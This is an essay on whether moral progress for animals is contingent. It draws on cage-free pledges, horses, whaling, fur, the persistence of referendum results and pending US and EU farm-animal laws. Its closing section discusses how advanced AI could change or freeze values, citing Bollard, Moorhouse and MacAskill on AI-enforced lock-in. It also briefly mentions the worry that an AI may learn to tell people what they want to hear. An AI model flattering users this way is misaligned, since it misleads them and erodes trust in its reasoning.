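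Whether a campaign hastened a change or caused one that would never have happened otherwise matters more than any of the statistics. Suppose a company uses the eggs of a million caged hens. A campaign that brings its cage-free pledge forward by 15 months spares hens a total of 1.25 million years in cages. If the company would never have changed without the campaign, hens are spared a million years in cages every year it keeps its pledge.

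Some companies' behaviour suggests that they wouldn't have changed on their own. Hershey and Danone reached 100% cage-free eggs, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods quietly removed their pledges, according to Ohlemeier. A company that drops a promise when few people are watching probably didn't want to make it. Food manufacturers also face little pressure from shoppers, who rarely think about the eggs in a loaf of bread. In California, the law would have forced supermarkets to change by 2022 anyway. So the pledges probably changed the outcome for many manufacturers in states without cage laws, and mainly the timing for supermarkets in states with them.

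### Horses and motor vehicles

Machines did far more for city horses than any law. In 1890 horses still pulled the streetcars on most American street railways, but by 1902 about 97% of the track was electric. New York had more than 100,000 horses in 1900, but by 1912 traffic counts there recorded more automobiles than horses. Nationwide, the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, as farmers bought tractors.

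Companies replaced horses with motors because motors were faster and cheaper and left no manure, and nobody had to persuade them that horses suffer. Bergh's society had stopped overloaded streetcars and made passengers get out, and it ran an ambulance for injured horses, but it never proposed that New York stop using horses. Without animal advocates, companies would have replaced the horses at about the same time.

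New machines don't reliably spare animals, though. The Victorian Web notes that the Victorians still depended on horses after the railways came. Trains brought more goods to the stations, and horses had to cart them from there, so Britain had more working horses than before. Cars and tractors didn't give horses a better life either. Owners sold many of them for meat and bred fewer to replace them.

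Tractors also helped make modern animal farming possible. American horses and mules had been eating the crops from about a quarter of the country's harvested land. Once tractors replaced them, farmers could use that land to feed people, cattle, pigs and chickens. Vitamin D supplements and antibiotics, developed in the same few decades, made it practical to keep hens indoors all year. As a result, farmers caged far more hens than the millions of horses that tractors had replaced.

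### Whaling after kerosene

People often say that kerosene saved the whales. Americans lit their lamps with whale oil, and their whaling fleet peaked at more than 700 ships in the 1840s. After Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859, kerosene from petroleum was much cheaper, and the fleet shrank.

But whalers elsewhere killed far more whales afterwards. Whalers killed about 300,000 sperm whales between the early 1700s and 1900, and about 760,000 in the twentieth century. Across all large species, the twentieth-century total was about 2.9 million. Steamships and explosive harpoons let whalers catch blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for rowing boats, and factory ships let them process the bodies at sea. Around 1905 chemists learned to harden liquid oils, so manufacturers could turn whale oil into margarine and soap, which gave it a new market after kerosene had replaced it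 in lamps.

Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to manage whaling, but for two decades it set quotas far too high. Whalers were still killing more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, to begin a few years later. The motion needed three-quarters of the votes cast, so it would have failed if two of the 25 had voted no. Environmental groups had made whales a popular cause in the 1970s, and several countries that did no whaling had joined the commission in time to vote.

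Even so, the moratorium didn't cause most of the decline. The annual catch had already fallen below 20,000 by 1982, because whales had become scarce and vegetable oils were cheap. Britain gave up Antarctic whaling in 1963 for those reasons, long before it had to. The moratorium helped bring the catch down further, to one or two thousand a year.

The ban's larger effect may have come later. Humpbacks and some other species have recovered well, and without a ban whalers could have hunted them again, as they had always done when a stock recovered. Japan, Norway and Iceland all resumed whaling under exemptions or objections. But few people now want to eat whale, even in Japan. Advocates seem to have changed the outcome for tens of thousands of whales, and possibly many more, depending on how large a market would have survived.

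### Fur

Campaigns, fashion and technology have all worked against fur at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. In the 1980s, advertisements in Britain mocked women who wore fur, and several department stores closed their fur salons. American sales also fell steeply after 1987, but the stock market crashed that year, some mild winters followed, and fake fur was improving.

The later history of mink farming counts against the idea that wealth reduces cruelty. World production roughly halved in the early 1990s, to over 20 million pelts a year, then grew to more than 80 million by 2013 because people in China and Russia had become rich enough to buy fur coats. Western campaigners had changed fashions in London and New York but had little influence in Chinese cities such as Harbin.

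Animal groups estimate that farmers killed about 140 million animals for fur in 2014 and around 20 million a decade later. Advocates had obtained 1,017 fur-free pledges from companies, and a review that Mendez and Peacock cite partly credits these for the decline. Gucci's 2017 pledge was particularly influential because other luxury brands soon copied it. But prices had crashed in 2014 after farmers bred too many mink. Chinese demand also weakened, and the coronavirus then closed farms in Denmark and the Netherlands. Production fell much faster than attitudes changed, which suggests that market conditions caused a good deal of the decline.

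The national bans look more like the campaigners' achievement. Britain outlawed fur farming in 2000, when only about a dozen mink farms were left, and more than a dozen other European countries have done the same. A declining industry can recover, as mink farming did after the 1990s, but not in a country where it has become illegal. Changing fashion may explain when British fur farms became few, but campaigners won the ban that stopped them from coming back when prices rose.

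### Rules about use and bans on use

Nearly all of these laws restrict how people may use animals without ending the use. Martin's Act let a carter work his horse all day as long as he didn't beat it wantonly. The Brambell committee recommended more room for animals kept in barns. The 1958 federal law that requires American slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them doesn't cover poultry, although chickens make up more than nine-tenths of the land animals killed for food in the United States.

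A cage-free hen, too, lives only as long as she lays well. Mendez and Peacock give a typical laying cycle as 60 to 72 weeks, which producers can extend to about 109 before replacing her. Going cage-free may improve her life a lot, but it is closer to the laws of the 1820s that limited how planters could punish slaves than to emancipation. Anthis and Anthis conclude from the history of antislavery that such partial reforms are more likely to build momentum than complacency, provided that advocates present them as steps toward ending the institution. Britain went from those laws to abolishing slavery in about ten years. More than two centuries after the cattle act, people eat far more animals than they did when it passed.

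Lawmakers have completely banned bull-baiting, commercial whaling, fur farming and, in Europe, testing cosmetics on animals. Each was a small business by the time it became illegal, and most people could give it up without noticing. A ban seems to require both that advocates demand it and that hardly anybody still needs the banned use. Horses are the one case where people largely stopped using an animal they had depended on, and that happened because motor vehicles replaced them.

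The killing of male chicks may show how campaigns and technology can combine. Males of the laying breeds lay no eggs and put on little meat, so hatcheries kill them on their first day, about 330 million a year in the European Union according to FarmingUK. Campaigners had objected for decades without effect. Governments under pressure from those campaigners then helped pay engineers to develop machines that identify a chick's sex inside the egg. Germany's highest administrative court ruled in 2019 that hatcheries could continue the killing only until such methods were ready, and Germany banned it from 2022. France began a ban soon afterwards, and the European Commission's draft would extend one to the whole Union after five years. With these machines, a ban costs only about a tenth of a cent per egg by the Commission's estimate, but hatcheries had no reason to buy them while killing the chicks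 was legal and cheaper.

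## Do reforms last once won, and do failed ones succeed later?

In 2000, Massachusetts voters rejected a ban on greyhound racing by about 51% to 49%, but in 2008 they approved one with 56% of the vote. If reforms like this were inevitable, most places that narrowly rejected one should approve it in a later vote within a few years. In Missouri, a reform that had passed was weakened. Voters there narrowly approved limits on commercial dog breeders in 2010, including a cap of 50 breeding dogs, and state legislators scrapped the cap within six months. Two cases aren't enough to show which outcome is typical.

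### Close votes as an experiment

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. A result counted as close if it was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He studied close votes because comparing states that passed a law easily with states that rejected it heavily tells us little, since their voters wanted different things to begin with.

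A measure that gets 50.4% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.6%. Rain on the day or an exciting race for governor could have reversed the results, so whether a measure wins a close vote is almost random. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers fit one curve to what happened after the losses and another to what happened after the wins, then measure the jump between the curves at the passing mark. If everything else changes smoothly with the share of the vote, only the win itself can explain the jump.

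Passing a referendum raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to Freitas-Groff's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies were adopted within the first few years or decades, but hardly any were adopted after that, so the gap remained.

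He attributes this to interest in an issue peaking around the vote and then falling, so that people don't try to repeal policies that passed or revive those that failed. He found no evidence that voters come to like a policy because they have it. He concludes that many policies are in force, or not, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences".

Charities that fund campaigns have often assumed that a win brings a law forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks it adds at least 100 years on average, but that estimate depends partly on extrapolation. If the gap averages 50 points over the first century, a win adds about 50 years in that time, and the rest must come from later centuries, which nobody has observed. Only votes held before the mid-1920s are old enough to provide any evidence about year 100.

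### Which laws last less well

Close votes may also be a poor guide to popular laws. In a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff simulated measures with more than 55% support and found that passing them had about a quarter less effect after 100 years, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually even if they fail at first. That would cut a 40-point effect to about 30 points. California's Proposition 12, the 2018 cage measure, won more than 60% of the vote, so the lower figure fits it better.

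Passing a law also made somewhat less difference where the issue was likely to attract more interest afterwards. This probably applies to farm animals, since pork producers have money at stake and lobbyists to defend it. Failed proposals often came back in a weaker form where legislators could negotiate the details. Cage rules are easy to negotiate because a law can vary the floor space, the species covered and the deadline. A state that rejects a cage ban might therefore decide ten years later to require bigger cages instead.

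Otherwise the effect was about the same across subjects and for both important and trivial policies. Freitas-Groff has too few cases on any one kind of policy to tell whether animal measures differ. Some animal measures that passed narrowly have lasted, and others have not. Missouri's dog-breeding law, which passed by a margin well within his definition of a close vote, barely lasted a winter. California banned the sport hunting of mountain lions in 1990 with 52% of the vote, and six years later 58% of voters rejected a measure that could have allowed the hunting again.

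### Towns that voted again

Local votes on protecting land seem at first to follow a different pattern. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines 1,640 referendums held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. In each, voters decided whether to fund the preservation of open space, such as a farm that a developer might otherwise buy. The paper uses the same method as Freitas-Groff, and checks that towns where a referendum narrowly passed were similar in income, education and other characteristics to towns where one narrowly failed.

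Losing a referendum led towns to try again. Within five years, towns that had narrowly lost held an average of 0.47 more referendums than towns that had narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. Most of the extra votes came within a year. Second attempts passed about half the time, and Gill and colleagues conclude that over a quarter of the losing towns later passed a measure. But on average, the losing towns never caught up with the winning towns in money.

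For some of those towns, a short delay may have been as bad as a permanent defeat, because a second vote three years later can't save a field if a builder has already put houses on it.

### How both results can be true

The land study followed towns for five years, and Freitas-Groff followed policies for up to a hundred. Suppose 28% of places where a reform narrowly lost adopt it within five years, which is roughly what the land study found. How many adopt it later depends on whether the rest keep trying. The middle column of the table shows what happens if 28% of the places still without the reform adopt it in every five-year period. The last column shows what happens if only 40 places in 100 have campaigners who keep trying, and 70% of those still without the reform adopt it in each period.

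| Years after the narrow loss | Everyone keeps trying | Only 40% keep trying |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 48% | 36% |
| 20 | 73% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 40% |

The columns are indistinguishable after five years but differ enormously after a century, when the last column is close to Freitas-Groff's figure of just under 40%. The two studies cover different kinds of policy, so the match is only illustrative, but it shows that quick recoveries in some places are compatible with permanent failure in most.

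A first defeat only delayed the policy in towns that tried again and won, but where campaigners gave up, the defeat has lasted for as long as anyone has measured. Freitas-Groff thinks small groups largely decide which happens, because they choose whether to take up a policy at all.

Repeat votes also mean that his main estimate understates what a campaign achieves if nobody else would have run it. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains the difficulty, which is that the gap between winners and losers some years later reflects both the first vote and any that followed. The usual correction is

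*G*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) + Σ *d*(*h*) × *E*(*t* − *h*), summed over *h* from 1 to *t*.

Here *G*(*t*) is the measured gap after *t* years, and *E*(*t*) is what a win would add if nobody voted on the issue again. *d*(*h*) is how much a win now changes the chance of passing a measure *h* years later, and it is usually negative because winners have less reason to try again. If laws always stayed in force once passed, *E* would be 1. If the *d* terms then added up to −0.28, the measured gap would be 0.72. Freitas-Groff's version of this correction raises his estimate from a little over 40 points to about 60. It assumes that a win on the first attempt has the same lasting effect as a win on the fifth, which he acknowledges is a strong assumption.

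This evidence doesn't refute the view that the great moral reforms were inevitable, because most state referendums concern taxes, bonds and rules that few people think about. Reforms with a mass movement behind them may behave more like the middle column. Michigan's men rejected women's suffrage by only 760 votes in 1912 and by a wide margin in 1913, then approved it in 1918, two years before a constitutional amendment would have given women the vote anyway. Few states have an animal movement as large as the suffrage movement, so a cage ban that narrowly fails may have nobody to bring it back.

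### Congress and California's pork law

Opponents of animal laws can keep trying too. Proposition 12 bans the sale in California of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very cramped crates, even if the farm is in Iowa. The US Supreme Court ruled in the law's favour in 2023, so pork producers wanted Congress to pass the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have stopped states from applying such rules to farms elsewhere.

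On 30 April 2026, the House of Representatives passed a version of the Farm Bill, the law that sets national farm and food policy, with the act included (Moynihan, 2026, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*). The version that the Senate's agriculture committee approved in September left out the act. So did the compromise text that the two chambers' negotiators released on 6 December (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*). Congress had until 11 December to pass that text.

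Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override state farm-animal laws through Congress. The group campaigned against the act, which it says also threatened similar laws in 14 other states. Five failures are weak evidence that the laws are safe. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, all five would still have failed about a third of the time, and the laws would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten more. By comparison, only about 1% of Freitas-Groff's narrow winners were lost every five years.

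Pork producers seem unlikely to lose interest. They lost a Senate committee vote 11 to 10 in the summer, and *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language* (AG Information Network of the West, 2026) reports that they promised to keep fighting.

Some farmers now defend the law. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer, told Moynihan that he gets about 5% more for hogs he sells in California and could lose that market. Humane World Action Fund says more than 5,300 farmers and producers opposed federal overrides. Freitas-Groff found no general tendency for policies to create their own supporters, but a law that makes some producers invest in better housing may be an exception.

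Other people defended Proposition 12 for reasons that had little to do with pigs. The Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna appealed to states' rights and objected to helping "a Chinese pork giant", apparently Smithfield Foods. Such allies can save a law, but they might not support the next animal protection law.

### Europe's promised cage ban

European campaigners have been trying to get a promised law written. In June 2021 the European Commission said it would propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, covering every species named in the petition it had received. It missed the deadline and set no new one, so the petition's organizers took it to court in March 2024. A year later, the commissioner for animal welfare promised to phase out cages one sector at a time, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission commits to presenting proposals by 2026*.

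The organizers won their case on 25 November 2026, but the ruling did not ban cages. Apelblat (2026) explains in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'* that the court faulted the Commission for not giving a new timetable. The Commission has that duty only while it still intends to act, so the ruling seems to leave it free to drop the plan.

The European Commission hasn't yet settled its plan to end cages for laying hens. In its July 2026 livestock strategy, it promised new rules for hens and broiler chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027, Økologisk Nu reports. It expected to present the poultry law on 9 December. According to FarmingUK, a leaked draft would give existing egg farms 12 years to remove their cages, which could mean 2040 if the law took effect in 2028. New or refurbished buildings would have to be cage-free within a year. Britain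 has proposed ending the same cages by 2032 but hasn't settled its plan either.

The timing here looks contingent, and it matters a great deal to the hens because several generations of them will live in cages before 2040. For pigs, even the timing is unclear. One of the organizers told Apelblat that over 90% of sows in the European Union give birth in cages.

### Repeals, delays and bans on cultivated meat

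Outright repeals of animal-protection laws seem to be rare. The best-known American example is in Chicago, where the city council banned the sale of foie gras (the liver of force-fed ducks or geese) in 2006 and repealed the ban two years later, after restaurateurs and the mayor ridiculed it.

Governments more often suspend or postpone a law than repeal it. When bird flu drove up egg prices in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free rule for 120 days. The same year, New Zealand postponed new limits on farrowing crates, the narrow stalls in which sows give birth, from 2025 to 2035. Delays are easier to defend than repeals because a government can say it still agrees with the aim.

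Some lawmakers have also banned the sale of cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter, and these bans may make it harder to replace animal farming. Italy did so in 2023, and Florida and Alabama followed in 2024. By the end of 2025, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had banned it too, and Indiana and Texas had imposed two-year bans. Supporters often said they wanted to protect farmers and ranchers.

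Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in laws passed by legislatures, though with fewer cases. If it holds here, the permanent bans on cultivated meat could last for decades, even if voters later want to buy it. The same inertia should work against the bans in Indiana and Texas, which expire in 2027 unless legislators renew them. The permanent bans may still be fragile, because hardly anyone could buy cultivated meat when they passed, so few people cared. If it becomes cheap and good, shoppers and companies will have a reason to fight the bans.

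### Laws that outlive the values behind them

A law can survive after people stop believing in the original reason for it, because they have come to support it for a different one. In 1893 Swiss voters banned the slaughter of animals without stunning, which made kosher slaughter illegal. Many supporters wanted to make life harder for Jews. The ban is still in force, but its defenders today cite the animals' pain. The government proposed relaxing it in the early 2000s, then dropped the proposal because of opposition from animal-welfare groups and others.

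A practice can stay gone even after the ban on it is overturned. Catalonia's parliament banned bullfighting in 2010, and Spain's Constitutional Court struck the ban down in 2016. Promoters were then free to hold bullfights in Barcelona again, but years later they still hadn't, presumably because too few people there wanted to watch.

Whether a cage law survives or is repealed is weak evidence of whether people still care about hens. Farm Sanctuary's *Don't Let Factory Farms Silence Voters*, a campaign page, says that eight in ten American voters support bans on cruel confinement in their own states, but most states have no such law. A second vote is better evidence of what people value than a law nobody has revisited, so California's 1996 vote on mountain lions is better evidence than the law's survival over the previous six years.

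Voters may get fewer chances of this kind. *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955-2024* (Matsusaka, 2025) found that state legislatures proposed four constitutional amendments to restrict direct democracy for every one to expand it. It found little sign that legislatures were trying to block particular policies. But if citizens find it harder to put measures on the ballot, existing animal laws will be safer from repeal by referendum, and new ones will be harder to pass in states that lack them.

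## How advanced AI could change the way moral concern develops

Moral change has usually been slow because it depended on campaigners organizing, younger generations replacing older ones, or the invention of technologies such as the motor. An AI transition could speed up some of these processes, but it could also end the conditions that let values change.

### Bollard's scenarios

Lewis Bollard works on farm animal welfare at Coefficient Giving, a funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *What Could AI Mean for Animals?* (Bollard, 2023) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for the next few years, and another pair for after AI outperforms people at every intellectual task.

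In the optimistic near-term scenario, AI helps companies design cheaper and tastier meat substitutes, while sensors help protect the animals still on farms. The company AudioT listens for chickens' distress calls, and the Smartguard system prompts a sow to move when she is about to crush her piglets. In the pessimistic scenario, AI makes factory-farmed meat even cheaper. Microsoft's software helped a shrimp producer raise its output per acre by 50%, presumably by crowding the shrimp, and breeders may use AI to make chickens grow even faster than their bodies can bear.

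Bollard leans towards the pessimists. The meat industry quickly took up antibiotics and mechanized slaughter, which saved money, but mostly ignored inventions that helped only animals. One of his examples is a machine that sexes chicks inside the egg. Hatcheries had little reason to buy it where killing chicks was still legal.

Newer products raise the same doubt. Payne (2026), in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*, reports that AI can now detect pain in farm animals, and that critics expect it to do more to strengthen factory farming than to improve it. At China's biggest pork producer, robots that their maker calls "senior veterinarians" monitor millions of pigs. In Species Unite's *AI robots will be in charge of animal welfare*, an advocate who saw the system said that it tracks health but not welfare. Farmers have a financial incentive to detect illness in pigs, but not boredom.

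For the longer term, Bollard's optimists imagine enough wealth to make cruel but efficient practices unnecessary, substitutes that are better than meat, and rational AIs that persuade people to extend their concern for some animals to all of them. His pessimists imagine factory farms across the galaxy, permanent indifference to animals, and vast numbers of sentient AIs that people exploit as they do animals.

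He accepts neither, since the world could already afford to end factory farming many times over, and the AIs of 2023 mostly repeated people's inconsistent moral views. He also doubts that settlers would take farms into space, because farming is a cumbersome way to feed a colony and digital settlers wouldn't eat. One participant in *AGI & Animals* (2026), however, thought people were more likely to take factory farms with them than wild nature. He is a bit more hopeful about the long run, because an animal's body limits how efficient a farm can become, while AI that designs food from cells can try combinations that never evolved.

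### Why past progress may not continue

MacAskill has since written for Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to hold the right values after the transition and act on them. They think this is unlikely even under fairly good conditions. They accept that views about slavery, democracy and women have improved, but consider this weak evidence about the future.

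Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, much as Gwern does, that people who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has moved towards the right ones. They add that several explanations of this movement give no reason to expect more of it. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead if, for instance, the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Countries may have conformed to one another to keep the peace and to trade. Or liberal and egalitarian societies may have an advantage in industrial economies, which could disappear when human labour loses its economic value. Modernization theory would then be a less reliable guide to the future, even if it is right about the past. Workers would also have less power in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because strikes would not be a threat if machines did the work.

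They also think people overestimate how much progress there has been. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. Finally, much past progress came from groups that campaigned for themselves, which chickens can't do. AI may add more groups in the same position, since developers could design digital minds that never complain.

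Apparent agreement today may not last. People with quite different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in directions ten degrees apart are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

This is a good argument against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, which is the essay's subject. Two people who both think that only happiness matters could still disagree about which experiences are happiest, and according to the essay, most of the future's possible value depends on such details. Protecting hens requires much less agreement. People with incompatible ideas of utopia could all oppose keeping a hen in a cage. So the argument about the walkers weakens the default view only a little,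 while the growth of factory farming and chickens' inability to speak for themselves weaken it a good deal.

In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader called Rafael suggests that if society will probably miss the ideal future anyway, people should work on reliably improving their current situation. Moorhouse replies that he hopes working towards this and working towards the ideal future would involve similar actions in practice, since concentrated power, for example, looks bad for both.

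### Better advice and better evidence

Optimists can answer that moral reasoning has been slow because people are bad at it. The essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. AI could reason better, and could show people their factual mistakes and contradictions. A lot of moral disagreement may result from such errors. For instance, people may disagree about fishing because they disagree about whether fish feel pain.

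Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much more reflection after the transition to advanced AI but doubt that it will lead people to agree. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. Others may see no reason to defer to the strange future self they would become after a thousand years of reflection, even if told that this self would think differently. Brown and Hanania give these doubts some support, since both eat meat while conceding that they can't defend it.

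It is also unclear how much AI will help with moral philosophy. One contributor to the thread warns that developers train AI best where answers are easy to check, and philosophical answers are hard to check. AI might then get better at making bad arguments convincing, which would slow philosophy down. Another replies that AI should speed up philosophy more than most sciences, because philosophy needs only thinking while science also needs experiments, which take time. Moorhouse shares some of the first contributor's worry, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like and an AI may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

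New evidence may do more than new arguments to widen moral concern. The abolitionists' diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* moved people who already knew that such ships were cruel. A continuous record of pain in a shed of 30,000 hens might also move people, but the farmer owns the sensors and has little reason to publish the results. AI may also make other evidence less persuasive. In a comment on *What could AI mean for animals?*, the newsletter version of Bollard's essay, a reader worries that fake footage will make the public indifferent to real film from farms.

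### When everyone is rich

Another reply is that abundance will make people more generous, because each extra dollar someone spends on herself satisfies her less, while there are always more animals to help. Suppose she gets ln *c* units of satisfaction from spending *c* dollars on herself, and *a* × *s* units from spending *s* dollars on animals. The next dollar she spends on herself gives her about 1/*c* units, and a dollar spent on animals always gives her *a*, so she keeps the first 1/*a* dollars and gives away the rest. If *a* is one in a million, she keeps the first million dollars. On an income of $500,000 she gives nothing, and on $100 million she gives 99%.

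If this described most people, billionaires would give away nearly everything. *Convergence and Compromise* puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. A 5% return on that is $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants may also have no limit. People might want to collect galaxies, or pay for a million happy copies of themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a larger share of spending will probably be altruistic after the transition, but they don't expect altruistic spending to make up most of the total or to go to the right causes.

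Extra wealth from advanced AI is unlikely to make much difference to farm animals by itself. Helping them would not take most of that wealth, but Europe's cage reforms are cheap and have still taken decades.

Cheap meat substitutes might help animals if people want them. *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* argues that people may not, because many prefer "natural" food, and that AI could strengthen this preference. Rich people also pay less attention to food prices, so if AI makes people richer, cultivated meat could lose its main selling point just as it becomes the cheaper option. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* summarizes an August 2025 interview in which Bollard similarly said that culture and politics will stand in the way of alternatives, even if AI invents excellent ones.

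A commenter on the post about factory farms says that effective altruists who don't work on animals seem about 99% sure that advanced AI will end factory farming, while most of those who do work on animals see a real risk that it won't. Advocates may have doubts because they are too attached to their cause to believe that AI will achieve its goal, or because they know better how people behave around meat.

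Patient altruists could also end up owning a larger share of the world's wealth, because they save money that others spend. But if their wealth grows at 5% a year and everyone else's at 3%, a group that starts with 1% of the world's wealth needs about 230 years to own half of it. After 40 years it has just over 2%. Patient people may also be saving for something that doesn't help animals.

### Paying people to spare animals

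Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. People who care strongly about animals could pay people who care less to treat animals better, for example by paying shops to discount alternatives to meat. AI could find such deals and enforce the contracts at very little cost.

Whether this would work for meat depends on how much people would want to be paid to give it up. Suppose 1% of people care strongly about animals, and everyone else would give up slaughtered meat in return for 1% of their income. With equal incomes, each person in the caring minority would have to pay 99% of her income. Everyone getting richer wouldn't help if the payment people wanted rose in proportion to their incomes. But if a good substitute meant the majority would switch for 0.01% of income, each person in the minority would pay only about 1% of hers.

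The same sort of bargaining allows extortion. Someone who is indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who care about animals pay. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value, though they admit they have not studied the problem closely. Majorities can also block trades by banning what a minority wants to buy, as several American states have done with cultivated meat. Trade also does little for animals if a small group holds all the power and nobody in it cares about them.

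These arguments made MacAskill more hopeful overall. In *What We Owe the Future*, he thought the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. He now says 5% to 10%. This is a personal judgment about everything of value, so we can't infer from it how likely hens are to be freed from cages.

### How values could stop changing

Trade and reflection both need time, and MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that there may not be much of it. He says nobody has permanently fixed a society's values, partly because rulers die, can't choose what the next generation will think and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI could remove all three limits.

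**Institutions that AI enforces.** A dominant government could try to make its constitution permanent by training an AI to enforce the text, building police and military robots that obey this AI, and storing copies of it in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. If officials suspected that the working version had drifted, they could load the original and compare the two. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could bind each other to a treaty in a similar way, provided each could check what the other's AIs would do. This kind of enforcement would preserve a constitutional guarantee of traditional farming even if hardly anyone still wanted the meat, or a ban on cages even if egg producers fought it.

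Very long lives could make moral views, and the laws based on them, last longer. Tsunayoshi's laws protecting dogs ended in the month he died. If he had never died, or had left copies of himself in every government office, they might still be in force. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Long lives matter in democracies too. The replacement of old voters by young ones could explain perhaps half of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage, so without deaths support might have risen only half as much. If people who grew up eating cheap chicken are still voting and shopping in 300 years, they may still want it, despite every argument against it.

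MacAskill expects that most new minds will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A regime wouldn't need to suppress dissent if it had designed a population that agreed with it. People could also edit their own minds. For example, a believer might ensure that no evidence could change his faith, and others might face pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty.

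**AI trained on present values.** Developers train AI on what people have written and adjust it to what people approve of, and most of those people eat meat. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* cites a 2026 study by Coghlan, Parker and Lederman, who found that the main AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and standards bodies almost entirely neglect animals. If people take moral advice from such systems, and later systems learn from what those people write, today's attitudes could keep reinforcing themselves without anyone intending it. This is probably the easiest of these mechanisms to reverse, since developers retrain their models often and the training text includes Singer's arguments for animals as well as text that treats them as food.

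**Advanced AI could end the outside shocks that force change.** British warships pushed Brazil into enforcing its ban on the slave trade, and invading armies freed Germany's forced labourers. A world government would have no rival that could do this. MacAskill expects that rapid improvement in AI could turn one country's small lead into dominance over all the others. If a dictator gained that dominance, he would not have to defend his views in open debate, so he might never reconsider them. Inventions could also run out. Motor vehicles replaced working horses although nobody built them for the horses' sake, and once people have invented nearly everything, no later machine will spare another animal in this way.

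Values could also become fixed without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first can keep it. A society that farms animals could then keep farming them for as long as it liked, and outsiders who objected could not stop it. MacAskill thinks such settlement could come surprisingly soon, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

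A government could also gain permanent control in stages. If it is secure for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last good chance to change a society's values may therefore come before the technology to make them permanent exists.

### Would anyone fix the treatment of hens?

The obvious objection is that civilization has always been in flux, and people have often believed that their own order would last forever. MacAskill replies that a long period of change can still end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. But the ball stops because of friction, and he needs something that will act on societies in the same way. AI enforcement and very long lives could do so in principle, though nobody has yet seen either work, and he says he isn't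 confident these things will happen. He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, over how good the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Another problem with the lock-in argument is that people lock in what they care about, and the founders of a new world order may not care enough about animals to include them. A permanent constitution with no provisions on animals would leave later generations free to protect them. Bollard is unsure that AI will lock in anything, good or bad, as long as humans stay in control.

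Rules that don't mention hens could still harm them. A permanent guarantee of property rights would cover a farmer's flock unless someone wrote in an exception, and a promise to respect traditional ways of life might cover his farming methods. Long-lived voters could also keep eating chickens without intending to decide anything about them.

### A race in numbers

A small model shows how much depends on timing. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Imagine a society that has no strong concern for animals. While it lacks such concern it gains it at a rate *g* of 2% a year, and while it has it, it loses it at a rate *k* of 1% a year. In continuous time, the chance that it has strong concern after *t* years is

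*p*(*t*) = *g*/(*g* + *k*) × (1 − exp(−(*g* + *k*)*t*)).

The chance is 17% after 10 years and 63% after 100, and it levels off at 67%, because gains and losses then balance.

Suppose advocates double the rate of gain to 4% for the first ten years and then stop. The chance at year 10 is then about 31% instead of 17%, a gap of 14 points. The gap then shrinks by about 3% a year, the sum of *g* and *k*, because some societies that gained concern early lose it again, while others gain it without the campaign. It is about 4 points by year 50 and about 1 point by year 100.

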